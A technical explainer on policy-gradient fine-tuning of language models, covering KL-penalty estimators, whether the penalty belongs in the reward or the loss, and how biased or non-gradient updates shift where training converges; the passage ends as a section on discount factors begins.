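# Why policy updates that are not the gradient of the intended objective end at the wrong policy

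## Policy gradients and the KL penalty in language-model fine-tuning

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning adjusts a trained language model so that its answers score higher on some measure of quality. The model samples answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and an optimiser shifts the model's parameters slightly to make the higher-rated answers more likely. Developers first used it on a large scale for chat assistants, with scores learned from human preferences, and later for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Many recipes also penalise drift from the original model.

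The score and the KL penalty together form the objective, a single number that training should increase. Gradient ascent does this by moving the parameters along the objective's gradient, the direction of steepest increase. Several widely used implementations of the penalty move the parameters in a different direction, so training converges to a policy other than the one that maximizes the objective, or doesn't converge. Nearly all of the difficulty in explaining this comes from the fact that the model being trained also generates the samples it is trained on.

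### Policy, reward and reference

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This distribution over answers is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y)$ or just $\pi$, where $\theta$ is the parameters and $y$ is an answer. The prompt is fixed, so it is omitted from the notation. The *reward* $r(y)$ is the score of an answer. It may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a checker that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed model, usually the one from which fine-tuning started.

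Reward alone is a poor objective for a language model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best answer, or shares it among the best if several tie. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The paper cites losses of fluency and diversity in tasks including translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more practical reason for the KL penalty: a learned reward model has errors, and a policy that maximises its score without restraint may exploit them.

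The usual penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It comes in two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

Both are nonnegative and equal zero only when the two distributions are the same. The left-hand one, the *reverse KL*, averages over the policy's own samples, and the right-hand one, the *forward KL*, averages over samples from the reference. They behave very differently when the policy is far from the reference. For example, if there are only two possible answers and the reference gives the first a probability of 0.2, a policy that gives it 0.999 has a reverse KL of 1.60 and a forward KL of 5.03. As the policy's probability for that answer approaches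 1, the reverse KL levels off at log 5, about 1.61, while the forward KL grows without limit. The reverse KL penalty therefore stays finite when the policy drops an answer that the reference sometimes gives, but the forward KL penalty becomes infinite.

Sources use the name "reverse KL" for different divergences. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron, Jain and colleagues, 2025) and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* use it for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, while *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses it for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$. Below, "reverse KL" means $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but it is safest to check the formula in any given paper.

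### The intended objective and its optimum

The intended objective is expected reward minus the reverse KL, weighted by a constant $\beta>0$ that sets the strength of the penalty:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

It predates chat assistants; Korbak and colleagues trace it to work by Natasha Jaques and others in 2017, under the name "conservative fine-tuning". Its optimum has a closed form, which an appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in a few lines. Put both terms under one average and pull out $-\beta$:

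$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

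Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, the only way to raise $J$ is to shrink the divergence from $\pi^*$, and that divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$. So the optimum is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the total rescaled to one. (A real network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly, in which case the best it can do is the nearest policy in the sense of this last divergence.)

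A toy problem makes the formula concrete, and it is small enough to solve by hand for every variant of the penalty. There are two answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The reference gives the good answer probability $q$. The optimum multiplies the odds of the good answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and so gives it probability

$$p^*=\frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta}+1-q}.$$

| $q$ | $\beta$ | Factor on the odds, $e^{1/\beta}$ | Intended probability of the good answer |
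|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.649 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9998 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.069 |

In the last row, the optimal policy gives the good answer with probability only 0.069 because the reference almost never gives it and the penalty is fairly strong. A training run that ended at 0.3 would have a higher reward but a worse value of the objective. Lowering $\beta$ would raise the optimal probability.

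### The gradient of an average

To raise the expected reward by small steps, an optimiser needs $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)]$. The sum over all possible answers is far too long to compute, so the gradient has to take the form of an average over samples. The trick is the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which is just the derivative of the logarithm rearranged:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi(y)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

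Policy gradient methods sample answers from the policy $\pi$, compute for each answer $y$ the direction $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ that would make it more likely (called the score function in statistics), and weight that direction by the answer's reward.

The same identity shows that the score function averages to zero, because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

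A common use of this is the *baseline*, a constant subtracted from every reward. Subtracting it leaves the average step unchanged and can make individual steps much less noisy.

In the two-answer problem a single parameter is enough. Let $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ be the policy's probability of the good answer. The score function is then $1-p$ for the good answer and $-p$ for the bad one, which average to $p(1-p)-(1-p)p=0$, as they must. The reward part of the gradient comes to $p(1-p)$, and differentiating the whole objective directly, with no sampling at all, gives

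$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=p(1-p)\left[1-\beta\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)\right].$$

The bracket is positive when $p$ is below $p^*$, negative when $p$ is above $p^*$, and zero at $p^*$. A correct sampled update must average to this expression.

Rewards are the easy case, since $r(y)$ does not change when the parameters do. A penalty that contains $\pi$ does change. For a general quantity $f_\theta(y)$ the product rule gives two terms:

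$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[f_\theta(y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla f_\theta(y)]}_{\text{the quantity changes}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[f_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)]}_{\text{the sampling distribution changes}}.$$

Tang and Munos call the first the path-wise part and the second the score-function part. For a fixed reward, the path-wise part is zero, so the policy gradient consists only of the score-function part.

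The problem starts with automatic differentiation, which libraries such as PyTorch use to compute gradients from code. It traces the arithmetic from the parameters to the loss and applies the chain rule backwards. The sampled answers enter that arithmetic as fixed data, and, as Shah and colleagues note, the software cannot propagate derivatives back through sampling. Differentiating the batch average of $f_\theta(y)$ therefore gives an estimate of only the path-wise part of the gradient.

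How much this loses depends on $f$. For example, the average probability that a policy gives to its own samples, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi(y)]$, equals $p^2+(1-p)^2$ in the two-answer problem. At $p=0.8$ its true derivative with respect to $\theta$ is 0.192, but automatic differentiation of a sampled average gives 0.096 in expectation, which is half the true value. This error does little harm because the direction is still right. If $\pi(y)$ were replaced by a plain reward, which does not depend on $\theta$, the same code would return zero and nothing would train. Policy-gradient code avoids this by differentiating $r(y)\log\pi(y)$ with $r(y)$ held constant, which produces the score-function part. Code that adds a penalty does not automatically include this part for the penalty.

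### Three estimates of the penalty

The reverse KL is a sum over all answers too, and Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, describe its exact computation for two arbitrary language models as intractable. Practitioners estimate it from samples. Most of them pick from three formulas that Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared in a short blog post. For an answer $y$ drawn from the policy they are:

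$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},\qquad k_2=\frac12\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^2,\qquad k_3=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}-1+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The first estimator, k1, is the quantity that the reverse KL averages. It is correct on average but noisy, and it is negative for many samples even though the KL is never negative. Squaring, as in k2, removes the negative values and most of the noise but introduces a bias. That bias is small when the two policies are close, because the average of k2 and the true KL then have the same second-order expansion. To get k3, Schulman added $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi-1$ to k1. This term averages to zero under the policy because the ratio averages to $\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=1$. Adding any multiple of it would leave the mean unchanged, and he chose a multiple of one because $\log x\le x-1$ then guarantees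 that k3 is never negative.

As a quick check, if the policy in the two-answer problem gives the good answer probability 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.2, the exact reverse KL is 0.223.

| Estimate | Value on the good answer | Value on the bad answer | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.916 | −0.470 | 0.223 |
| k2 | 0.420 | 0.110 | 0.265 |
| k3 | 0.316 | 0.130 | 0.223 |

On average, k1 and k3 both equal the true KL, while k2 overestimates it by about a fifth. The standard deviation of k3 is less than a seventh of k1's. Schulman found the same pattern with pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2%. When the true KL was 0.5, the bias of k2 grew to 25%, and the standard deviation of k3 was only slightly lower than that of k1 (1.7 times the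 true KL, compared with 2 times). He concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2.

That verdict holds only if the samples come from the policy in the denominator of the ratio. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, the average of k3 no longer estimates either KL divergence. The comparison also covers only the values of the estimates. Schulman's post is about measuring a divergence, often just as a diagnostic during training, and does not discuss the effect of differentiating the estimate.

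### In the reward or in the loss

An estimate $\hat k$ of the penalty can enter training at two places. Putting it *in the reward* means subtracting $\beta\hat k$ from the reward as a plain number, which the software does not differentiate. Putting it *in the loss* means leaving the reward alone and adding $\beta\hat k$ to the loss, the quantity that the software differentiates and the optimiser pushes down. Per sample, the two updates are

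$$\big(r-\beta\hat k\big)\nabla\log\pi(y)\quad\text{(in the reward)},\qquad r\,\nabla\log\pi(y)-\beta\,\nabla\hat k\quad\text{(in the loss)}.$$

By the product rule, the full gradient of the penalty is the sum of a score-function part and a path-wise part. The first placement includes only the score-function part and the second only the path-wise part, so neither is right in general, and most combinations of estimate and placement give a wrong gradient.

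The older practice puts k1 in the reward. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of the first chat assistants, does this in language-model fine-tuning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model's score arrives at the last token and each token is penalised by its own log-ratio. PPO also needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, whose predictions of future reward serve as the baseline.

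Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, removes that second network. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers (64 in their experiments) from a recent copy of the policy. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, applies to every token of that answer. GRPO multiplies it by an importance weight, the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the copy that sampled it, and clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from one. GRPO then averages over the tokens of each answer and over the group. It also moves the KL penalty into the loss, computing k3 at every token, with $\beta=0.04$ in the original experiments. Shao and colleagues do this because it keeps the advantage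 simple to calculate, and they use k3 because it is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, which is true of its value. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes putting the KL term in the loss as standard, and according to *What Broke & Why* (2026) nearly every GRPO implementation still uses k3 there.

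## When an update that is not the gradient changes where training ends

Whether training converges to the intended policy depends on the average step at and near the intended optimum. Some updates that differ from the gradient still end at that policy, and some that are not the gradient of any function converge reliably. Two warnings in the conclusion of *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah et al.) are therefore too strong as general statements, though both hold in many cases. The first is that steps that are not the gradient of the desired objective "will produce undesired optima". The second is that steps along a non-conservative field, one that is not the gradient of any function, are "a recipe for instability".

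### Where small steps can settle

Each training step moves the parameters by a step size $\eta$ along a direction computed from sampled answers. The average of that direction at a given $\theta$ is the *expected update* $G(\theta)$. When $\eta$ is small, the parameters hardly change over many steps, the random errors mostly cancel, and training stays close to the curve $d\theta/dt=G(\theta)$. It can settle only at a *rest point*, where $G=0$, because anywhere else the average step keeps moving the parameters. (The policy can also approach a limit while the parameters never settle. In the two-answer problem, $\theta$ goes to infinity as the probability of the good answer approaches 1.)

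A rest point is useful only if training returns to it after a small disturbance. Near a rest point, the update is approximately $M\delta$, where $\delta$ is the displacement from the rest point and $M$ is the Jacobian of $G$, its matrix of derivatives. An eigenvalue of $M$ with a negative real part makes displacements shrink, and one with a nonzero imaginary part makes them rotate. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) restates the standard test, which is that training with small enough steps converges to the rest point from nearby if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and does not if any has a positive one. If all the real parts are zero, the test is inconclusive.

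Exact gradient ascent on $J$ passes this test at an ordinary maximum $\theta^*$ because $M$ is then the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of $J$, whose eigenvalues are all negative there. If a sign error reversed every step, $\theta^*$ would still be a rest point, but training would move away from it.

To see what happens when the update is wrong, write it as the gradient plus a bias, $G=\nabla J+b$. At the intended optimum $\nabla J$ is zero, so $G(\theta^*)=b(\theta^*)$. The optimum is still a rest point only if the bias vanishes there, however large or small the bias is elsewhere. If it does not vanish but is small, the new rest point lies at some nearby $\theta^*+\delta$, and a first-order expansion gives its position:

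$$0=\nabla J(\theta^*+\delta)+b(\theta^*+\delta)\approx H\delta+b(\theta^*),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\approx-H^{-1}b(\theta^*).$$

The shift is the bias divided by the curvature, so the same bias moves the rest point further when the objective is flatter. The formula requires an invertible $H$ and a bias that changes little between the two points. If the bias changes quickly, the matrix to invert is $H$ plus the bias's matrix of derivatives.

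In the two-answer problem with $q=0.2$ and $\beta=0.5$, the second derivative of $J$ at the intended probability $p^*=0.649$ is $-\beta p^*(1-p^*)=-0.114$. Suppose a bug adds a constant 0.02 to the average step. The formula gives a shift of $0.02/0.114=0.176$ in $\theta$, which raises the probability to 0.688. Solving $G=0$ exactly gives a probability of 0.690.

A weaker penalty makes the same mistake more serious. With $\beta=0.1$ the intended probability is 0.9998, and a constant push of $-0.02$ lowers it to 0.961, so the bad answer appears about once in 26 samples instead of once in 5,500. The formula is useless here, since it predicts a shift of about $-1{,}100$ in $\theta$ when the true shift is $-5.4$. It uses only the curvature at $p^*$, where the objective is almost flat, but the objective is much steeper a short way below $p^*$.

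A bias can also remove the rest point. At $\beta=0.5$, the gradient above $p^*$ pulls $\theta$ back with a strength of at most 0.073. A constant push of 0.08 overcomes this everywhere, so $\theta$ grows without limit and the policy ends up giving only the good answer. This policy has the highest expected reward, but it is not the optimum of the stated objective.

### What convergence theory guarantees

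Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is usually described as minimising a loss $f$, which here is $-J$. Tadić and Doucet (2017), in *Asymptotic Bias of Stochastic Gradient Search*, analysed SGD with step sizes that shrink to zero but add up to infinity, so that the noise averages out and only the bias remains. They proved that the parameters converge near the minima rather than to the minima themselves, and applied the result to policy-gradient learning. For smooth enough (analytic) losses, if the parameters stay bounded and the bias is eventually at most $\varepsilon$, the final distance to the set of points with zero gradient is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^r$, with $r$ between 0 and 1.

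An exponent below 1 is necessary because some optima have no curvature. If $J=-\theta^4/4$, a constant bias $\varepsilon$ moves the rest point from 0 to $\varepsilon^{1/3}$, so a bias of 0.001 shifts it by 0.1.

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, drew a distinction that bears more directly on the claim about undesired optima. They bound the bias by

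$$\|b(\theta)\|^2\le m\,\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2+\zeta^2.$$

The $m$ term shrinks with the gradient and vanishes at the optimum, while $\zeta$ allows for a bias that remains there. If $\zeta=0$ and $m<1$, SGD can still drive the gradient to zero, though it needs more steps. If $\zeta>0$, the paper can guarantee only that the average squared gradient falls to about $\zeta^2/(1-m)$, and it constructs a case that stays at this level. It also bounds the loss itself under a further condition that ties the size of the gradient to the remaining loss. Reducing the step size shrinks the noise term in this bound but not the $\zeta$ term. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) derives a similar floor under assumptions that cover the many earlier ones it surveys.

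With $\zeta>0$, descent may not even stay near the optimum. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example in which the loss is $|x|$ for $|x|>1$ and, between $-1$ and $1$, curves smoothly to a minimum at zero. They subtract 2 from every gradient. Beyond $x=1$ the true gradient is 1, so the computed gradient is $-1$, and descent moves away from the minimum forever, whatever the step size.

These guarantees depend on whether the bias persists. *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (Song, Weissmann and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence to the exact optimum, on an event of high probability, when the bias fades quickly enough. If the step sizes fall like $i^{-\kappa}$ at step $i$ and the expected bias like $i^{-a}$, then $\kappa$ must lie between ½ and 1 and $\kappa+a$ must exceed 1. Bias that comes from having too few samples can realistically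 meet this condition. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) notes that the bias of Monte Carlo estimates is usually of order $1/N$ for $N$ samples, so enlarging the batch on a schedule can make it fade at any chosen rate. But a KL penalty with the wrong derivative is wrong on average, so its bias would remain even with infinitely many samples.

A biased update can be the better choice for a run of limited length. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025), which concerns preference training for reasoning models, bounds the final error of SGD by a floor made up of the squared bias and the product of the variance, the step size and a smoothness constant. It therefore mixes two gradient estimates in the proportion that minimises the combined error, accepting some bias to reduce noise. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Stochastic Approximation Scheme*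 (2019) finds the same trade-off in a policy-gradient method, where a setting that reduces the bias also increases the number of iterations required.

### Updates that are not the gradient of any function

An update may differ from $\nabla J$ and still be the gradient of some other function. Training then climbs that function, and the only problem is that its maximum may be at a different policy from $J$'s. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) uses the usual definition of a *conservative* vector field, which is one that is the gradient of a scalar function, called its potential. A non-conservative update has no potential, so there is no function that training climbs by following its gradient.

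A simple test follows from the fact that the order of differentiation does not matter. If $G=\nabla\Phi$ for a twice continuously differentiable function $\Phi$, then

$$\frac{\partial G_i}{\partial\theta_j}=\frac{\partial^2\Phi}{\partial\theta_j\,\partial\theta_i}=\frac{\partial G_j}{\partial\theta_i}\qquad\text{for all } i,j,$$

so the Jacobian of $G$ must be symmetric. If it is asymmetric at even one point, $G$ cannot be a gradient in any neighbourhood of that point. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, used this test to prove that a standard policy-gradient update is not in general a gradient, and some KL penalties computed token by token fail it too. Conversely, if the Jacobian is symmetric at every point of the parameter space, integrating $G$ along straight lines from a fixed starting point recovers a potential. With only one parameter the test is empty,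 so every continuous update in the two-answer problem is the gradient of something.

The simplest example of a non-conservative update has two parameters, $x$ and $y$. Let the intended objective be $J=-(x^2+y^2)/2$, which has its maximum at the origin, and add a rotation of strength $\omega$ to its gradient:

$$G=-(x,y)+\omega(-y,x),\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-\omega\\ \omega&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries differ whenever $\omega\ne0$, so $G$ is not a gradient. The rest point is still the origin, because both parts of $G$ vanish there and their sum vanishes nowhere else. The eigenvalues $-1\pm i\omega$ have negative real parts, so for any $\omega$ the origin is stable if the steps are small enough. The path spirals inwards instead of going straight in.

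The difficulty is that the steps may have to be very small. One step of size $\eta$ multiplies the squared distance from the origin by $(1-\eta)^2+\eta^2\omega^2$, which is less than 1 exactly when

$$\eta<\frac{2}{1+\omega^2}.$$

| Rotation $\omega$ | Largest stable step size | Distance left after one step at the best step size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.0198 | 99.5% |

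At $\omega=10$, reducing the distance a hundredfold takes more than 900 steps even at the best step size, whereas without rotation a single step of size 1 reaches the optimum. A step size of 0.1 would be cautious for the plain gradient, but at $\omega=10$ it increases the distance by 35% at every step, because each step follows a straight line along the tangent of the spiral and overshoots the curve. A run that starts at a distance of 0.01 passes 1 after 16 steps.

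Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, proved the general form of this bound. For an eigenvalue with real part $-a$ and imaginary part $c$, the step size must be below $\frac{2}{a}\cdot\frac{1}{1+(c/a)^2}$. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second tries to distinguish them from real ones. Each network follows its own gradient, so the combined update need not be the gradient of any single function. In one experiment, the data formed eight tight clusters on a circle. During 20,000 steps of ordinary training, the generator jumped between clusters and never converged. Most eigenvalues near the equilibrium were close to the imaginary axis, so the update mostly rotated around the equilibrium and moved towards it only slowly. A modified update that moved the eigenvalues away from that axis converged smoothly.

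*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) splits the Jacobian of the players' combined update into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the update is gradient descent on an implicit function. If the symmetric part is zero, the update in continuous time conserves a quantity, and in the simplest example it circles the equilibrium forever. The warning about instability is most accurate in this second case, because with discrete steps a pure rotation multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ each time, so the parameters spiral outwards at any step size $\eta$.

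For updates between these extremes, whether a normal learning rate will work depends on how strong the rotation is relative to the pull towards the rest point. An asymmetric Jacobian alone doesn't predict instability. The experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators* don't establish whether rotation makes training with KL penalties unstable, because the paper attributes its unstable runs to bias and noise in the gradient rather than to rotation. One of its biased configurations, k3 in the loss, trained stably.

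### Harmless departures from the gradient

A baseline changes individual steps but not the expected update, so it does not move any rest point. The warning against updates that are not the gradient makes sense only for the expected update. If it applied to individual steps, it would rule out baselines and every gradient computed from samples.

Rescaling changes the expected update. Suppose $G=P\,\nabla J$ for some matrix $P$ that may depend on $\theta$. Mescheder and colleagues show that the rest points do not move if $P$ is invertible. They can still lose stability, since $P=-I$ turns ascent into descent. If $P$ is symmetric and positive definite, a small enough step increases $J$, and ordinary maxima remain stable.

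The *natural gradient* is a rescaling of this kind. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the policy changes when the parameters do. *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* (2026) describes it as the direction of steepest improvement per unit of KL divergence. In the two-answer problem, the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, the factor in front of the bracket in $dJ/d\theta$. Dividing by it leaves only the bracket, which is still zero at $p^*$, but changes how fast the policy gets there. When the policy almost never gives the good answer, that factor makes the ordinary gradient tiny but does not shrink the natural gradient.

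A rescaled update can fail the symmetry test and still end training at the maximum of the intended objective. For example, multiplying the gradient of $J=-(x^2+4y^2)/2$ by the positive-definite matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it gives $G=(-2x-4y,\,-x-8y)$. Its cross-derivatives differ ($-4$ and $-1$), so $G$ is not the gradient of any function. The eigenvalues of its Jacobian are about $-1.4$ and $-8.6$, both real and negative, so training converges to the maximum at the origin without spiralling.

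The reason is that symmetry depends on the choice of parameters. Plain gradient ascent in one set of parameters becomes rescaled gradient ascent in another, so the same run can pass the symmetry test in one set and fail it in the other. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) notes, in the context of games, that the Jacobian of a vector field depends on the coordinates and has no geometrical meaning of its own.

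These guarantees require that $P$ does not depend on the individual sample. Suppose a sampled gradient is $+1$ nine times out of ten and $-9$ otherwise. Its average is zero, but dividing each sample by its own size gives an average of $+0.8$. Common optimisers such as RMSProp divide by a running average of gradient size over many recent steps, which makes the effect much weaker. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* derives convergence rates for these optimisers when the gradients are biased. The rates include one error term from the adaptive steps and another from the bias.

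An update does not need to be a rescaled gradient to keep the intended optimum. It is enough that it points sufficiently uphill and shrinks along with the gradient. Suppose there are positive constants $c$ and $C$ such that

$$G\cdot\nabla J\ge c\,\|\nabla J\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|G\|\le C\,\|\nabla J\|,$$

and let $L$ bound the curvature of $J$. An average step then raises $J$ by at least $\big(\eta c-\tfrac12L\eta^2C^2\big)\|\nabla J\|^2$, which is positive whenever $\eta<2c/(LC^2)$. In the rotation example $c=1$, $C^2=1+\omega^2$ and $L=1$, so this gives exactly the earlier limit of $2/(1+\omega^2)$. At $\omega=10$ the update is 84 degrees away from the gradient and still increases the objective, provided the steps are tiny.

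Ajalloeian and Stich's condition with $\zeta=0$ and $m<1$ is a stricter version of the same requirement, and the rotation example satisfies it only for $\omega<1$. Top-$k$ compression, which reduces communication between machines by sending only the $k$ largest of the $d$ gradient entries, also satisfies it. This update is heavily biased, but without noise it still converges to a point with zero gradient. A constant push, however small, fails these conditions because it stays the same size as the gradient shrinks to zero near the optimum.

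An update can be useful even when it isn't the gradient of any function and doesn't end at the best possible answer, as in temporal-difference (TD) learning. TD learning trains a predictor of future reward by moving each prediction towards the reward just received plus the prediction for the next state. The next state's prediction depends on the same parameters, but the update treats it as a fixed number. *Unit Tests for Stochastic Optimization* (2013) plots a small example in which the vector field of updates is exactly the gradient of a quadratic combined with a slight rotation.

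Nota and Thomas summarise the known guarantees for the simplest version, TD(0). If the predictor is linear in its features and the data come from the policy whose rewards it predicts, TD(0) converges under standard conditions to a single rest point. The error at that point is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest error the features allow, and the multiple depends on how strongly the method discounts later rewards. With nonlinear predictors, such as neural networks, TD can diverge. So convergence is possible without a potential, but it needs a separate proof, which may not hold in a slightly different setting.

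### A hidden objective for single choices

For a large class of updates, rotation cannot occur at all. Consider a policy that makes one choice from a finite list, and an expected update in which the weight on each option depends only on that option and its current probability:

$$G(\theta)=\sum_y f_y(\pi_\theta(y))\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y),$$

where each $f_y$ is continuous. Every update of this form is the gradient of some function. To construct it, integrate each weight and add up the results:

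$$\Phi(\theta)=\sum_y F_y(\pi_\theta(y)),\qquad F_y(p)=\int_{1/2}^{p}f_y(u)\,du.$$

By the chain rule, $\nabla\Phi=\sum_y F_y'(\pi_\theta(y))\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=G$, which completes the proof. The lower limit of ½ avoids integrating from zero, where some weights become infinite, and changing it only adds a constant to $\Phi$. The argument holds however the network computes the probabilities. It also holds for an average over a fixed set of prompts, since a sum of gradients is a gradient.

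The sampled updates of the previous section have this form if we treat a whole answer as one choice. They weight $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ by $f_y(\pi(y))$, and their average over samples from the policy is $\sum_y\pi(y)f_y(\pi(y))\nabla\log\pi(y)$, which is the expression above. The correct update uses the weight $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, for which the construction gives the intended objective $J$ up to a constant.

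The hidden objective also makes it easy to find where training will end. If the policy can adjust each option's probability freely and training ends with every probability above zero, all the weights $f_y(\pi(y))$ must be equal, because otherwise moving probability from an option with a lower weight to one with a higher weight would increase $\Phi$. If every weight decreases as its option becomes more probable, $\Phi$ is a concave function of the probabilities, and there is only one policy with equal weights and every probability above zero.

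Suppose a programmer penalises the difference $\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ instead of the logarithm of the ratio. The weight is then $r(y)-\beta(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, and the hidden objective is the expected reward minus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\sum_y(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^2$. In the two-answer problem, the weights are $1-\beta(p-q)$ for the good answer and $\beta(p-q)$ for the bad one, which are equal at $p=q+1/(2\beta)$. With $q=0.2$ and $\beta=1$, training converges to $p=0.70$, whereas the intended objective is highest at $p=0.40$. The run would look healthy, with a stable policy and a high reward, because it correctly maximises the hidden objective instead of the intended one.

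Random search does the same thing deliberately when it estimates a gradient by evaluating the objective at randomly perturbed parameters. *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* (2022) notes that its gradient estimators are biased for the objective of interest but unbiased for a modified one.

The lemma does not apply when the weight on one answer depends on the probabilities of the others, as it does if the algorithm divides rewards by their spread under the current policy. It also does not cover updates that weight each token by that token's own probability. How often the model reaches the second token depends on the probabilities it gave to the first, so changing the parameters that control the first token also changes the update for the second. Unless the reverse effect is equal, the Jacobian is asymmetric and there is no hidden objective. Nota and Thomas's counterexample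 has this structure, with only two consecutive choices.

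## Dropping the discount factor from the policy gradient

The best-known non-conservative update comes from general reinforcement learning, where most policy-gradient code leaves a discount factor out of the gradient formula. In this setting, an agent makes a long series of choices. At each step $t$ it observes a state $S_t$, takes an action $A_t$ and receives a reward $R_t$. A language model fits this description if the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token.

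### Where the discount factor belongs

The *discounted return* of an episode is $R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2R_2+\dots$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts 0.7% as much. Discounting makes training easier because an action's effect on distant rewards is hard to estimate.

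Let $J_\gamma$ be the expected discounted return and $J_1$ the expected return without discounting. Let $V_\gamma(s)$ be the expected discounted return from state $s$ onwards, and $Q_\gamma(s,a)$ the same quantity if the agent takes action $a$ first. The policy gradient theorem gives the gradient of $J_\gamma$:

$$\nabla J_\gamma=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,Q_\gamma(S_t,A_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(A_t|S_t)\Big].$$

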